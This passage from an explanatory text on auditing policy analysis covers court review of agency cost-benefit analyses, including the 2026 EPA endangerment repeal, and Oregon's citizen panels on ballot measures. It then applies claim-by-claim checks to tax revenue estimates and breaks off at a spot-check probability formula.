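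- EPA had compared the ban with no further regulation and with nothing in between, so nobody could tell whether a milder rule would have been enough.
- It had ignored the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.
- It had not discounted benefits in the same way as costs. Discounting gives less weight to effects further in the future, so applying it unevenly tilts the comparison.
- It had counted benefits over an unreasonable period, and had possibly counted some costs twice.
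- It had leaned on benefits that it had not quantified. The court accepted that such benefits matter but would not let EPA use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

The judges did accept EPA's scientific judgement that all types of asbestos should be treated as equally dangerous. Cecot and Viscusi doubt that any one of the methodological flaws alone would have led the court to overturn the ban. The Fifth Circuit also applied a test that it considered stricter than the usual one, while the D.C. Circuit treats the two tests as the same. Michael Greve, a law professor, has suggested that this is why the challengers sued in the Fifth Circuit.

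*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) concerned a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that required companies to include shareholders' board candidates in the voting materials they send out. The law required the SEC to consider the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and investment. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule, finding that the SEC had failed to quantify some costs and had framed costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically". For instance, the SEC had described the benefits as if shareholders would use the rule often, but estimated the costs as if they would use it rarely.

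Assuming more election contests when counting benefits than when counting costs can make a net loss look like a net gain. Suppose each contested election brings $1 million in better management and costs $1.5 million to fight, a net loss of $500,000. An analyst who assumes 100 contests for the benefits and 30 for the costs would get $100 million minus $45 million, a net gain of $55 million.

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the agency had refused to consider cost when it decided to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The law required it to regulate if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". EPA estimated that the regulation would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits from cutting the toxic pollutants, but the equipment used to cut them would also reduce soot, which raised the total benefits to between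 $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. It did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis or decide whether the benefits of reducing soot should count, although counting them moves the rule's estimated benefits from far below its costs to far above them. The dissenters agreed that agencies should normally consider costs, but thought EPA had done so adequately at a later stage. The D.C. Circuit then remanded the rule without vacating it, so the limits stayed in force while EPA considered cost.

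### Evidence from many cases

Famous cases may be unusual, so several researchers have looked at larger samples. Cecot and Viscusi read a broad but not exhaustive sample of 38 appellate decisions that involved a cost-benefit analysis. Judges mostly stepped in when an agency had left out an important cost, benefit or alternative, or had failed to disclose how it got its results. They rarely rejected a rule over a disputed model or number. In just one case, a court struck down a rule after considering only a challenge to the assumptions.

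How closely judges examine an agency's economic analysis depends partly on the wording of the law. Bull and Ellig, in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, compared 33 appellate opinions from three decades. Judges were much stricter about the economics when the law listed specific costs and benefits or required the agency to choose a particular kind of option, such as the least restrictive one. When the law only required the agency to "consider" costs, some judges were just as strict and others deferred almost completely.

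An earlier paper by Bull and Ellig found that courts rejected 57 percent of challenges to agencies' analyses. Of the decisions that struck something down, 44 percent suggested that the agency had regulated too much and 56 percent that it had regulated too little. This is decent evidence against the common suspicion that judicial review of the economics always favours industry.

Carrigan and colleagues studied whether rules with better analysis are more likely to survive in court. They examined 126 major rules, proposed between 2008 and 2013, whose analyses trained evaluators had scored from 0 to 20. Courts later overturned at least part of 23 of them. Among the 53 rules for which the agency had explained how it used its analysis, each extra point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of losing in court. Quality made no detectable difference among the other 73.

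The result makes sense, but the statistics behind it are fragile. The main model has 25 explanatory variables and only 23 overturned rules, although the researchers got similar results without the control variables. They also counted every overturned rule, even though the judges' reasons may have had nothing to do with economics. If the finding holds, it creates a bad incentive, because an agency with a very poor analysis is safer in court if it never explains how the analysis affected its decision.

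### Are judges suited to this?

The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have defended close review of cost-benefit analysis by courts, and they discuss the asbestos and SEC cases. Their critics reply that judges lack the expertise, that lawsuits delay useful rules, and that litigation is a poor way to choose which analyses get reviewed.

Judges can spot many errors with little knowledge of economics, which weakens the objection that they lack expertise. For example, anyone can see that an analysis contradicts itself if it assumes shareholders will use a rule both often and rarely. On harder questions, judges tend to check whether the agency's evidence consistently supports one conclusion. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit rejected EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water because EPA had concluded that small amounts were safe. In 2003 the court accepted a goal of zero for uranium because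 the evidence conflicted and choosing between studies was EPA's job.

Judges struggle with questions of method that have no obvious answer. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service has to estimate the economic effects of protecting an endangered species' habitat. It used to count only the costs beyond those of the earlier decision to list the species as endangered. In 2001, an appeals court rejected this method in a New Mexico case, saying it made the analysis "virtually meaningless". In 2010, another appeals court upheld it in an Arizona case, calling it "more logical".

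The evidence on delay is mixed. When Congress relaxed the cost-benefit requirements on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency stopped doing the analysis because it thought that would speed up its rules. So the analysis did take time, but without it the public had nothing to check. Bull and Ellig found that agencies produced more thorough analyses after going through a court case over a similar rule, which suggests that the threat of review improves the analysis somewhat.

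Selective litigation is the most serious of the three problems. In interviews that Carrigan and colleagues cite, 25 senior federal officials mostly said that whether anyone sues depends on how expensive and controversial the rule is, and that the quality of the analysis has little effect. A careless analysis of an obscure rule may never reach a judge, so the absence of a court defeat is weak evidence that an analysis is good.

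### Two and a half years of fuel

In February 2026 EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, along with the 2009 "endangerment finding" behind them. EPA (2026) announced that this would save Americans over $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. That is a gross figure. Without the standards, vehicles would be cheaper to buy but would burn more fuel. The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) points out that EPA's own analysis also includes almost $1.5 trillion in costs from the repeal.

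Tsai (2026), writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* that one assumption turned a net cost of $180 billion into a net benefit of $790 billion. Under that assumption, EPA counted only the first two and a half years of fuel costs for each vehicle. Both numbers match the agency's technical analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026).

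| 2027–2055, $ billions, discounted at 3% | All fuel costs | First 2.5 years only |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper vehicles | +1,090 | +1,090 |
| Fewer chargers | +200 | +200 |
| Fuel, repairs, insurance, congestion and similar | −1,430 | −460 |
| Energy security, refuelling time and similar | −40 | −40 |
| Net effect of the repeal | −180 | +790 |

Only one line changes, by $970 billion, which is the whole difference between the two results. A much smaller change would flip the sign, since leaving out 13 percent of the $1,430 billion brings the net cost to zero.

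This is not the only assumption that reverses the result, however. EPA ran four scenarios at two discount rates.

| Net effect of the repeal, $ billions | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fuel prices, all fuel costs | −180 | +89 |
| Low oil price, all fuel costs | +250 | +320 |
| Reference fuel prices, 2.5 years | +790 | +600 |
| Low oil price, 2.5 years | +920 | +680 |

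A higher discount rate is enough on its own, because buyers save on the vehicle immediately and pay for the fuel later. A fall in the oil price from $91 to $47 a barrel is also enough. Tsai notes that oil was trading at $106 in April 2026, during the war with Iran, though one month's price is weak evidence about prices through 2055.

EPA's case for the shorter period starts with carmakers' claim that buyers will pay extra for about two or three years' worth of fuel savings. Buyers may be short-sighted, in which case the later savings are real money that they failed to consider. Or efficient cars may have drawbacks that the model omits, such as worse acceleration, which cancel out the later savings. EPA presented its two estimates as outer bounds. It conceded that counting all the fuel savings probably overstates the cost of the repeal and that counting only the early savings probably understates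 it.

Tsai replies that a buyer who ignores the later savings still gets them. A car that saves $100 a year for eight years saves about $600 in today's money, even if the buyer would have paid only $130 for the improvement. Tsai is right if buyers undervalue the savings because they are short-sighted. Tsai also says that EPA relied on a study that found buyers valued only 22 percent of future fuel costs and that tighter standards left people better off. EPA did cite that study, but it also cited five others and declined to favour any of them. The studies' preferred estimates ranged from 16 to 101 percent, so a fair reading of the evidence puts the answer somewhere between the two bounds.

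The short count is harder to defend for heavy trucks. EPA assumes in its model that trucking companies will buy technology that takes up to ten years to pay for itself, because fuel is a major business expense. But the agency counted only two and a half years of fuel for trucks, and acknowledged in a footnote that a longer period would increase the fuel costs. This resembles the SEC's mistake because EPA used one assumption to predict behaviour and another to value its effects.

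All four scenarios also leave out harm from climate change and air pollution. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 analyses of the standards did include the health effects of other pollutants. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from Resources for the Future, a research group that has remodelled the repeal, disputes both this omission and the treatment of fuel.

A court may never rule on any of these numbers. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, the rule itself, EPA bases the repeal on what it calls the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act, under which it has no power to set such standards. After *Loper Bright*, judges will decide that question without deferring to EPA. If they agree with EPA, the repeal stands even if it costs the country $180 billion. Harvard EELP expects challengers to argue that this reading conflicts with a 2007 Supreme Court decision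 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants (*Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The fuel estimate would matter more if EPA had to rely instead on its complaints about the standards' "enormous costs".

By mid-August 2026 the D.C. Circuit had not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. In July, about 20 states and several cities and environmental groups had asked the court to pause the case. Their motion, which Menton quotes, concerns EPA's claim that regulating vehicle emissions is futile. They say the final rule supports this claim with a new analysis whose data and methods EPA had not disclosed in the proposal. Menton calls the complaint trivial and the motion a delaying tactic. But if the motion is accurate, the public never had a chance to comment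 on the analysis, and courts have struck down rules for that reason.

### Health benefits without a price

In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said the dollar figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It still estimated the tons of pollution that the rule would prevent. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had valued human life at "zero dollars".

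*Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, defends EPA's decision to leave the dollar value of health benefits out of its turbine analysis as far less drastic than it has been portrayed. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base turbine standards on the best technology shown to work, taking its cost into account. The Act does not require EPA to weigh health benefits against the cost of the equipment, and the D.C. Circuit held in 1973 that EPA need not do so. The dollar values appeared only in the analysis that the White House requires, so leaving them out did not change the legal basis for the standards.

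This argument is a good legal defence of the turbine rule, but it is a weak reason for leaving health benefits without a dollar value. EPA is right that a single figure for avoided deaths can look more certain than it is, and Manski makes the same complaint about CBO scores. The remedy is to publish a range. If a table lists equipment costs but leaves the health column blank, many readers will assume the health benefits are zero.

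The omission would also be risky in a rule that does depend on comparing costs and benefits. In 2008 an appeals court rejected fuel economy standards for light trucks partly because the regulator had put no value on lower carbon emissions. The regulator argued that scientists disagreed about the value, but the judges answered that it was "certainly not zero". The D.C. Circuit had similarly held in 2004, in a case about truck drivers' fatigue, that uncertainty about the size of an effect does not justify ignoring it.

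### The errors judges catch

The cases in Cecot and Viscusi's sample give an auditor a rough idea of which errors are worth taking to court.

| What the agency did | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the effect of longer driving hours on truckers' health, which the law told it to consider | *Public Citizen v. FMCSA* (2004) | Agency lost |
| Did not disclose how its model of driver fatigue worked | *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers v. FMCSA* (2007) | Agency lost |
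| Discounted future energy savings at 10 percent a year without justifying the rate | *NRDC v. Herrington* (1985) | Agency lost |
| Made a "blatant" error of reasoning on a side issue in a rule on car bumpers | *Center for Auto Safety v. Peck* (1985) | Agency won |
| Chose a scientific model that critics disputed | *National Wildlife Federation v. EPA* (2002) | Agency won |

In the discount rate case, the court wanted a reason for the 10 percent figure even though the White House had recommended it. A different agency could probably have used the same rate and won by explaining it properly. The main weakness of this kind of audit is that courts usually accept a bad number if the agency gives a plausible explanation for it.

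Judges also do not rerun an agency's code, so they would tend to miss a mistake like the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet unless a commenter had already reported it. They judge the analysis by what the agency knew when it issued the rule, so they cannot determine whether its forecast came true.

A challenge to EPA's fuel estimate for cars would probably fail on this record, because the agency published both results and gave reasons for each. A challenge to the estimate for trucks would be stronger, because there EPA contradicted its own model.

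## Having a citizen panel judge competing analyses

Oregon has tried a check on analysis that comes before the decision, whereas courts review an analysis only after the government has decided. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about 20 randomly selected voters spend four days questioning both campaigns and outside experts about a ballot measure, a proposed law that the public votes on. They then write a page for the official guide that the state mails to voters. The guide also prints the campaigns' own arguments, and the Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (2016) carries a warning that the state has not verified them.

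### Four days and one page

Oregon's legislature authorised a trial in 2009 and made the review permanent in 2011, under a commission that chooses which measures to review. The 2009 law called for 18 to 24 voters to meet for five consecutive days, according to Gastil and Knobloch's *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*. The report covers the first two panels, which had 24 members each. According to the Oregon Legislature's *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission?*, organisers later cut this to about 20 people and four days, partly to save money. The change reduced panellists' combined time from 120 days to about 80. Each panellist receives roughly the average daily wage in Oregon, and the organisers also pay for travel, hotels, meals and, where needed, childcare.

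The procedure has five steps. The timings come from the five-day version that Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues observed for their *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews* (2013).

1. Draw the panel. Organisers take a random sample of registered voters and pick a group that matches the electorate in age, gender, party, education, ethnicity and place of residence. For a 2016 trial in Massachusetts, they chose 20 people from a pool of 10,000.
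2. Hear both campaigns. After a day of orientation, supporters and opponents present their cases and rebut each other.
3. Question experts. On the third day, panellists call witnesses, who may come from public agencies, universities or other organisations.
4. Test and rank the claims. Panellists discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on each claim. In 2010, a claim needed 14 of 24 votes to become a "key finding", which meant that those panellists considered it both accurate and relevant. Later panels also ranked the findings by importance.
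5. Write the page. It contains the key findings and the best arguments for and against. The state prints it with a notice, set out in Public.Law's *ORS 250.141*, that the opinions are not official.

### A $3 billion tax

Measure 97, on the November 2016 ballot, would have taxed a corporation's Oregon sales above $25 million at 2.5 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Business Tax Increase Initiative (2016)*. A citizen panel of 20 studied the measure that August and supported it 11 to 9. The panel's full statement is in a collection from the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021).

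| Question | What panellists wrote | Where they put it |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the tax raise? | $6 billion every two years, a 25 percent increase in state revenue | Key findings |
| Who would decide how to spend it? | The legislature | Key findings |
| Who would bear the cost? | Shareholders and investors would probably bear 75 percent, according to a law professor | Key findings |
| Who would bear the cost? | A typical family could pay $600 more a year, according to the state's Legislative Revenue Office | Case against |
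| Would it cost jobs? | It could cause "a 1% lack of creation of jobs" | Case against |

The panel's most useful correction was its finding that the legislature could spend the new revenue on its own priorities, although the measure's text promised all of it to education, healthcare and services for senior citizens. Panellists still expected much of the money to go to schools and healthcare, which already took about 80 percent of the state budget. They also left out supporters' claim, reported by The Skanner, that the state could hire more than 7,500 teachers.

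About a week after the panel finished, Willamette Week's *Measure 97 Is Wrong About Where Its Corporate Tax Dollars Would Go* (2016) described a legal analysis which concluded that about $250 million of the revenue, from sales related to motor fuel, would have to go to transportation. Neither side of the panel had raised this issue.

The panel did a worse job with the rival estimates of who would bear the tax. The Revenue Office assumed that consumers would bear 50 percent. The professor expected shareholders and investors to bear 75 percent, which would leave at most 25 percent for consumers. If the cost per family is proportional to the consumers' share, the $600 estimate would fall to $300 or less. The panel could have printed that range and explained what it depended on. Instead it put the professor's number among the key findings and left the official one to the opponents, so anyone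 who read only the key findings saw one side of the dispute. The opponents pointed out that the 50 percent was an assumption and that the actual burden on consumers "cannot be determined". The same caution applies to the professor's 75 percent.

The sentence about jobs is flawed in a simpler way, because readers cannot tell whether it means 1 percent of all jobs in Oregon or 1 percent of new jobs.

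In 2014, a citizen panel in Phoenix considered two reviews of a proposed change to city pensions. One found that the change would cost taxpayers $350 million, and the other that it would save them up to $500 million. The panel printed both estimates together and explained that the second review covered the whole proposal. The first apparently counted only the one section that lawyers thought was safe from a legal challenge. Voters could see that the cost depended partly on how the courts would rule.

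### How accurate the statements are

Gastil and Knobloch found no gross factual errors or logical fallacies in the 2010 statements. Knobloch and colleagues found no obvious errors or misleading sentences in the 2012 statements. The researchers had watched the panels, so they knew the material well. But Gastil had proposed such panels in a book published in 2000, and looking for obvious errors is a much weaker test than tracing each number to its source.

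Panellists described the cost of Measure 73, a 2010 proposal for longer prison sentences, in different ways. The official estimate was $1.4 million in the first year, rising to between $18 million and $29 million a year after five years. The 21 panellists who opposed the measure wrote that it would require $238 million over ten years. If costs rose steadily to $29 million in the fifth year and then stayed there, the ten-year total would be about $221 million, so the opponents' figure is above the top of the official range unless costs kept growing. The three supporters described the cost as "only 1/5 of 1% of the General Fund", and neither group printed the official range.

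Some key findings are value judgements. For example, the 2014 panel on labels for genetically modified food listed as a key finding that if shops are going to sell modified salmon, "we should label them". The panel also listed the claims that food prices did not rise in countries that introduced labels and that consumers would bear some of the costs, but did not reconcile the two.

Small changes in wording also matter. One version of a 2016 Arizona statement on legalising marijuana said a sales tax "could" generate over $80 million a year, while the version marked as final used "would". Manski's criticism of incredible certitude in official scores applies equally to amateurs.

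### What readers learn

Most of the evidence on voters comes from survey experiments. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled 13 of them, covering panels in five states from 2010 to 2018. Researchers randomly assigned registered voters to see a panel's statement or not, then asked them whether claims about the measure were true. Answers scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right). In all, 10,872 voters judged 82 claims.

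Reading the statement raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points, from 44 percent. (The paper also gives the readers' share as about 60 percent, a 16-point gain, but its other figures fit the smaller gain.) The average effect on accuracy scores was a small 0.18 standard deviations. People who read the statement got 50 percent of answers right, compared with 44 percent for those who read the official guide. Among voters who saw the official guide, adding the panel's page raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 60 percent.

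Readers did significantly better on 33 of the 69 claims with enough data and significantly worse on three, with no clear difference on the rest. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained significant.

These experiments measure how well readers absorbed what the panel had written, not whether the panel was right, because the questions covered claims that appeared in the statements. If a panel printed a wrong figure and the researchers accepted it, a reader who learned it would count as better informed.

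Már and Gastil (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, reported that reading the panel's findings on a ballot measure about genetically modified seeds made voters' beliefs more accurate, whatever their party or their views on the environment. Some of the largest gains were among people who would be expected to resist the findings because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept only the facts that suit one's side. The pooled study also found similar effects for Democrats and Republicans.

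Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, reanalysed the 13 experiments and found no difference in learning by sex, age or education. (A "minipublic" is a small, randomly selected group of citizens.) Asian, black and Hispanic voters learned slightly less than white voters. Among white voters, the share who were confident and correct was about 10 points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with about 7 points among Hispanic voters. The researchers suspect that minority voters doubt whether a panel of 20 includes anyone like them, but could not test this.

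The effect on votes is less clear. Polls in September 2010 put support for Measure 73 at 67 to 73 percent. The panel opposed it 21 to 3, and reading its statement doubled the number of voters at least leaning against, according to *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017). The measure still passed with 57 percent.

*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) reported that the Measure 73 statement also improved voters' knowledge. The later pooled study found no knowledge gain for Measure 73, the only one of the 13 ballot measures without one. If the pooled study is right, many readers may simply have followed the panel's 21 to 3 vote. Later panels in Arizona, Massachusetts and California printed arguments for both sides without a tally, so readers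 had no vote to follow.

### Objections to the panels

Organisers could steer a panel through the schedule, the moderators or the choice of ballot measure. Healthy Democracy, the nonprofit that designed the review and ran the Oregon panels, had lobbied for the law that created the review. The review's defenders can reply that both campaigns get equal time and that in 2012 the campaigns could comment on drafts. Researchers also asked panellists every day whether the moderators were biased. These are good protections against a slanted hearing as long as both campaigns take part and prepare properly.

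A panel also depends on which experts appear before it, as the law professor's prominence in the Measure 97 findings suggests. Panellists can call their own witnesses, but in four days they can hear only a few experts. Naming the source of a claim lets readers discount it. When a panel prints an estimate as a key finding, it should also print any official estimate of the same thing beside it.

Many voters never see the statement. The Oregon Legislature's *The Citizens' Initiative Review* reports that, among Oregonians surveyed by telephone after filling in their ballots, 29 percent had read at least one statement in 2010, 43 percent in 2012 and 44 percent in 2014. The 2010 figure comes from only 68 people. In each survey, at most 9 percent of those the pollsters tried to reach took part, and people who answer questions about politics probably read more about it than others do. If the 44 percent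 figure is accurate, a gain of 10 points among readers would raise correct answers across the electorate by about 4 points, which is modest but still represents a lot of voters for a panel of 20 people.

In experiments in three states, *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) found that voters were on average unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrusting them. The pooled study found that people with more faith in deliberation learned modestly more from the panels' statements.

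Money is the most practical problem. Oregon put the review into law without appropriating public funds for it, so the commission and Healthy Democracy have had to find private donors. Groups that spend heavily on ballot campaigns have also been less welcoming, because the panels compete with their advertising. Public funding is possible. Arizona's Clean Elections Commission paid for the 2016 panel there, and a Massachusetts bill would have paid for reviews from the state budget (Scholars Strategy Network, 2017). Public funding would free organisers from seeking donors before every election, but it would give legislators a way to punish a panel they disliked.

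### What a panel has to take on trust

Jefferson Public Radio reported at the time that several members of the Measure 97 panel struggled with the subject. All the panellists who studied a 2012 measure on corporate tax refunds felt they had heard enough to decide well, but that is weak evidence that they were well informed. A better response to this difficulty is to give panels questions they can answer.

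Twenty voters can judge whether a number is relevant to the choice on the ballot and whether their neighbours would understand it. They can also notice when one campaign responds to the other's objection by changing the subject. With Measure 97, they could ask the Revenue Office why it had assumed that consumers would bear half the tax, and judge whether the assumption was based on evidence or habit.

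They could not tell whether the office's model had correctly turned that assumption into $600 per family, or whether its data on household spending were sound. A panel has to take such calculations and data on trust unless someone independent has rerun the model, as the Congressional Research Service did with the Yale and PSL tax models. Organisers could commission that work before the panel meets and call the analyst who did it as a witness. Panellists would then be judging a disagreement between two analysts, a task that suits them much better than checking a spreadsheet themselves.

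### The review today

Besides the American trials, organisers planned to test the review on local issues in Finland and Switzerland in 2019, and Gastil and colleagues list both countries among the places that have tried it. Ársælsson and Gastil also cite research from Ireland in which a similar design increased voters' knowledge.

The commission and its panels remain in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250*, the state's law on ballot measures, and a manual that the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) revised in January still has a section on the commission. But being in the law does not guarantee funding for a panel, and the newest panels in the pooled experiments date from 2018.

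In *Can Voters Trust Each Other?*, Gastil (2022) proposed a cheaper version in which voters would assess a measure online without meeting. Language models could also make the technical work cheaper. During the Measure 97 hearings, for example, software with access to the revenue model could have recalculated the $600 for a consumer share of 25 percent before the witness left the room. Panellists should treat the software's answers like testimony from an invited expert, because whoever writes its instructions can influence them. Both campaigns would need to see those instructions, question the software themselves and have time to rebut its answers.

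## Breaking an analysis into claims that can be checked one by one

Oregon's panellists voted on the campaigns' claims one at a time, and an auditor can also assess a policy analysis claim by claim. Claim decomposition means splitting an analysis into separate statements, each with its own evidence and check. People who could not have produced the analysis can then check some of the statements themselves and tell a specialist exactly which ones remain.

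### The procedure

1. Write the conclusion as one sentence, with its number, unit, period and baseline.
2. List the claims it depends on. If the conclusion would survive a claim being false, leave that claim out.
3. Draw an arrow from each claim to every claim that relies on it. The result is a dependency graph. If the arrows form a loop, a claim is being used as evidence for itself.
4. Label each claim by type.
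5. Give each claim a check and a checker, and write down beforehand what would count as a failure.

Most claims in a policy analysis can be labelled as one of six types: arithmetic based on other numbers, claims about legal text (what a law provides), claims about a data source (what somebody counted or measured), causal estimates of how much one thing changes another, forecasts of what will happen, and value judgements about what is worth having.

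A claim's label determines what evidence could settle it. Finding a number in the cited study confirms its source, but if the number is a causal estimate, the study itself may be wrong. A sentence that needs two labels makes two claims, as in "The tax will raise $41 billion because rich people won't change their behaviour." The revenue figure is a forecast and the claim about behaviour is a causal estimate, so they need different checkers.

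### The top tax rate, claim by claim

The Congressional Research Service compared two open models. In one of them, the Policy Simulation Library (PSL) model, raising the top federal income tax rate from 37 to 39.6 percent increases revenue by $41.1 billion in calendar year 2026.

| Claim | Type | Relies on | Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The top rate in 2026 is 37 percent | Legal text | – | Read the law or a rate table | Anyone |
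| B. It starts at about $640,000 for single people and $770,000 for couples | Legal text | – | Read the law or a rate table | Anyone |
| C. The reform adds 2.6 percentage points | Arithmetic | A | Subtract 37 from 39.6 | Anyone |
| D. The model's sample has the right amount of top-rate income in past years | Data source | B | Compare it with tax statistics | Anyone for the total, an economist for the sample weights |
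| E. That income reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2026 | Forecast | B, D | Work out the growth it implies | Anyone for the growth rate, an economist for whether it is likely |
| F. People report the same income at the higher rate | Causal estimate | – | Compare with studies of past tax changes | An economist |
| G. The gain is 2.6 percent of $1.6 trillion | Arithmetic | C, E, F | Multiply | Anyone |
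| H. Congress should raise the rate | Value judgement | G, and much else | None | Voters and legislators |

People who quote the Congressional Research Service's number will often make claim H, though the Service itself does not. A reader can confirm claim A in a minute, for instance in the Service's *Federal Individual Income Tax Brackets, Standard Deductions, and Personal Exemption*, which lists the seven rates in force since 2018.

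Claim E comes from working backwards from the $41.1 billion gain. If nobody changes their behaviour, the gain is 2.6 percent of the income taxed at the top rate, so that income must be $41.1 billion ÷ 0.026, or $1.58 trillion. Multiplying this figure by 0.026 would only return the $41.1 billion, so checking it requires a figure for the same income from an independent source.

Two published totals could be mistaken for matches in this comparison, and the first looks exact. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayers in the Top Income Tax Bracket* (2021) reports that people who reached the top bracket in 2018 had nearly $1.6 trillion of taxable income, but only $780 billion of it was taxed at 37 percent. The rest fell into lower brackets or was capital gains and dividends, which have their own rates. *Taxing the Rich Can’t Close the Federal Deficit* (Michel 2026), from the Cato Institute,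 a libertarian think tank, finds $1.7 trillion of income above $1 million per tax return in 2023, but that also includes capital gains.

The correct comparison is between $780 billion in 2018 and $1.58 trillion in 2026, so top-rate income would have to grow 9.2 percent a year. Adjusted gross income, a broad measure of the income people report on their tax returns, grew 5.7 percent a year, from $11.6 trillion in 2018 to $15.3 trillion in 2023. If top-rate income had grown at that pace, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2026, and the tax increase would raise about $32 billion.

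The model may still be right, since incomes at the top may well have grown faster than the rest. The next step is to check this against the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats*, which include a table of taxable income by tax rate for every year up to 2023. Starting from 2023 rather than 2018 would also reduce the growth that has to be guessed from eight years to three.

Readers can also try the method on an official estimate. CBO's *Increase Individual Income Tax Rates* reports that $2.1 trillion of income was taxed at the four highest rates in 2019, and that JCT expected raising those rates by two percentage points to bring in $54.9 billion in 2024. Dividing $54.9 billion by 0.02 gives about $2.7 trillion of income taxed at those rates in 2024, which implies growth of 5.5 percent a year since 2019. The income JCT used is probably somewhat larger, because its estimate allows for changes in taxpayers' behaviour,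 but nothing in these figures looks odd.

Division can also expose a disagreement between estimates of different reforms. York, Watson and Li estimate in the Tax Foundation's *Lower the Top Marginal Individual Income Tax Rate to 35 Percent* that a two-point cut would cost $625.3 billion over 2027–2036. That implies an average of $3.1 trillion a year taxed at the top rate. Both models in the Congressional Research Service's comparison imply about $1.8 trillion a year for 2026–2035. The one-year difference in period is much too small to explain the gap. Readers can't determine the cause from the published totals, but they can ask the Tax Foundation about this specific discrepancy.

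### What needs an economist

Claim F is harder to check. Raising the rate to 39.6 percent cuts what a top earner keeps of an extra dollar from 63 cents to 60.4 cents, a fall of 4.1 percent. The Congressional Research Service cites elasticities between 0.12 and 0.40, which imply that taxable income would fall by 0.5 to 1.7 percent. On $1.58 trillion of taxable income, that fall would reduce tax revenue by $3 billion to $10 billion, leaving a gain of $31 billion to $38 billion.

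A layperson can follow this calculation but would struggle to say whether it is the right one. It applies the percentage only to income above the threshold, but the percentage might instead apply to everything those taxpayers earn. In 2018 their total income was twice the amount above the threshold, so the choice could roughly double the loss. An economist would also ask what people do to avoid the tax. CBO's examples include switching to tax-exempt bonds, taking more pay as untaxed benefits and passing off wages as capital gains.

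Simple multiplication can produce a badly wrong revenue estimate when a tax falls on very few people. In May 2025, President Trump proposed a 39.6 percent rate on income above $2.5 million for single people and $5 million for couples. ITEP's *Trump’s Proposed Higher Tax Rate on the Richest Taxpayers* (Wamhoff and Davis, 2025) used 2022 tax data for people with incomes above $10 million to arrive at just under $8 billion. It added 2.6 percent of $162 billion to 2.6 percent of another $176 billion, after reducing the $176 billion by a fifth for the pass-through deduction. The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out any behavioural response. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Raising Top Ordinary Rates* (2025) estimated that the same proposal would lose $0.2 billion in 2026 and raise only $2.3 billion in 2027. The first-year loss suggests that the modellers expected people to move income into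 2025 to escape the higher rate.

### Checking a report against itself

Readers can find some errors without any outside source. One of the reforms in the Congressional Research Service's comparison would cap the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000. The text gives revenue gains of $155 billion in the Yale model and $164 billion in the PSL model, then describes the second as "an approximately 5% smaller revenue loss". It should say a 5 percent larger revenue gain, as the report's own table shows.

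The same report has a few other slips:

- The PSL estimate for the state and local deduction in 2026 is $55.5 billion in one table and $55.6 billion in another.
- The text says the cap on that deduction rises by "1 percentage point" a year. It goes from $40,000 to $40,400, which is 1 percent.
- The text says it makes no meaningful difference that one model uses fiscal years and the other calendar years. That is fair for the ten-year totals but not for 2026, when the Yale figure for the top rate covers only nine months of the reform.

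None of these slips changes an estimate. They are still worth reporting, because someone will eventually quote the sentence without the table.

Comparing two documents can also reveal errors. York and colleagues say that the top rate applies in 2026 above $626,351 for single people and $751,601 for couples. Bivens (2025), in *Raising taxes on the ultrarich*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, gives almost the same threshold for single people, but for 2025. Thresholds rise with inflation each year, so they cannot both be right. Penn Wharton's figures for 2026 are $640,000 and $770,000, which suggests that York and colleagues printed the 2025 thresholds under the wrong year. Bivens also mistakenly gives the threshold for single people as the one for couples.

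### How much a spot check can find

A long analysis may contain hundreds of claims, and an auditor may have time for a tenth of them. Suppose there are N claims, k of them are wrong, and the auditor draws n at random and always recognises an error. The chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that contain no errors. With 400 claims and 40 checks:

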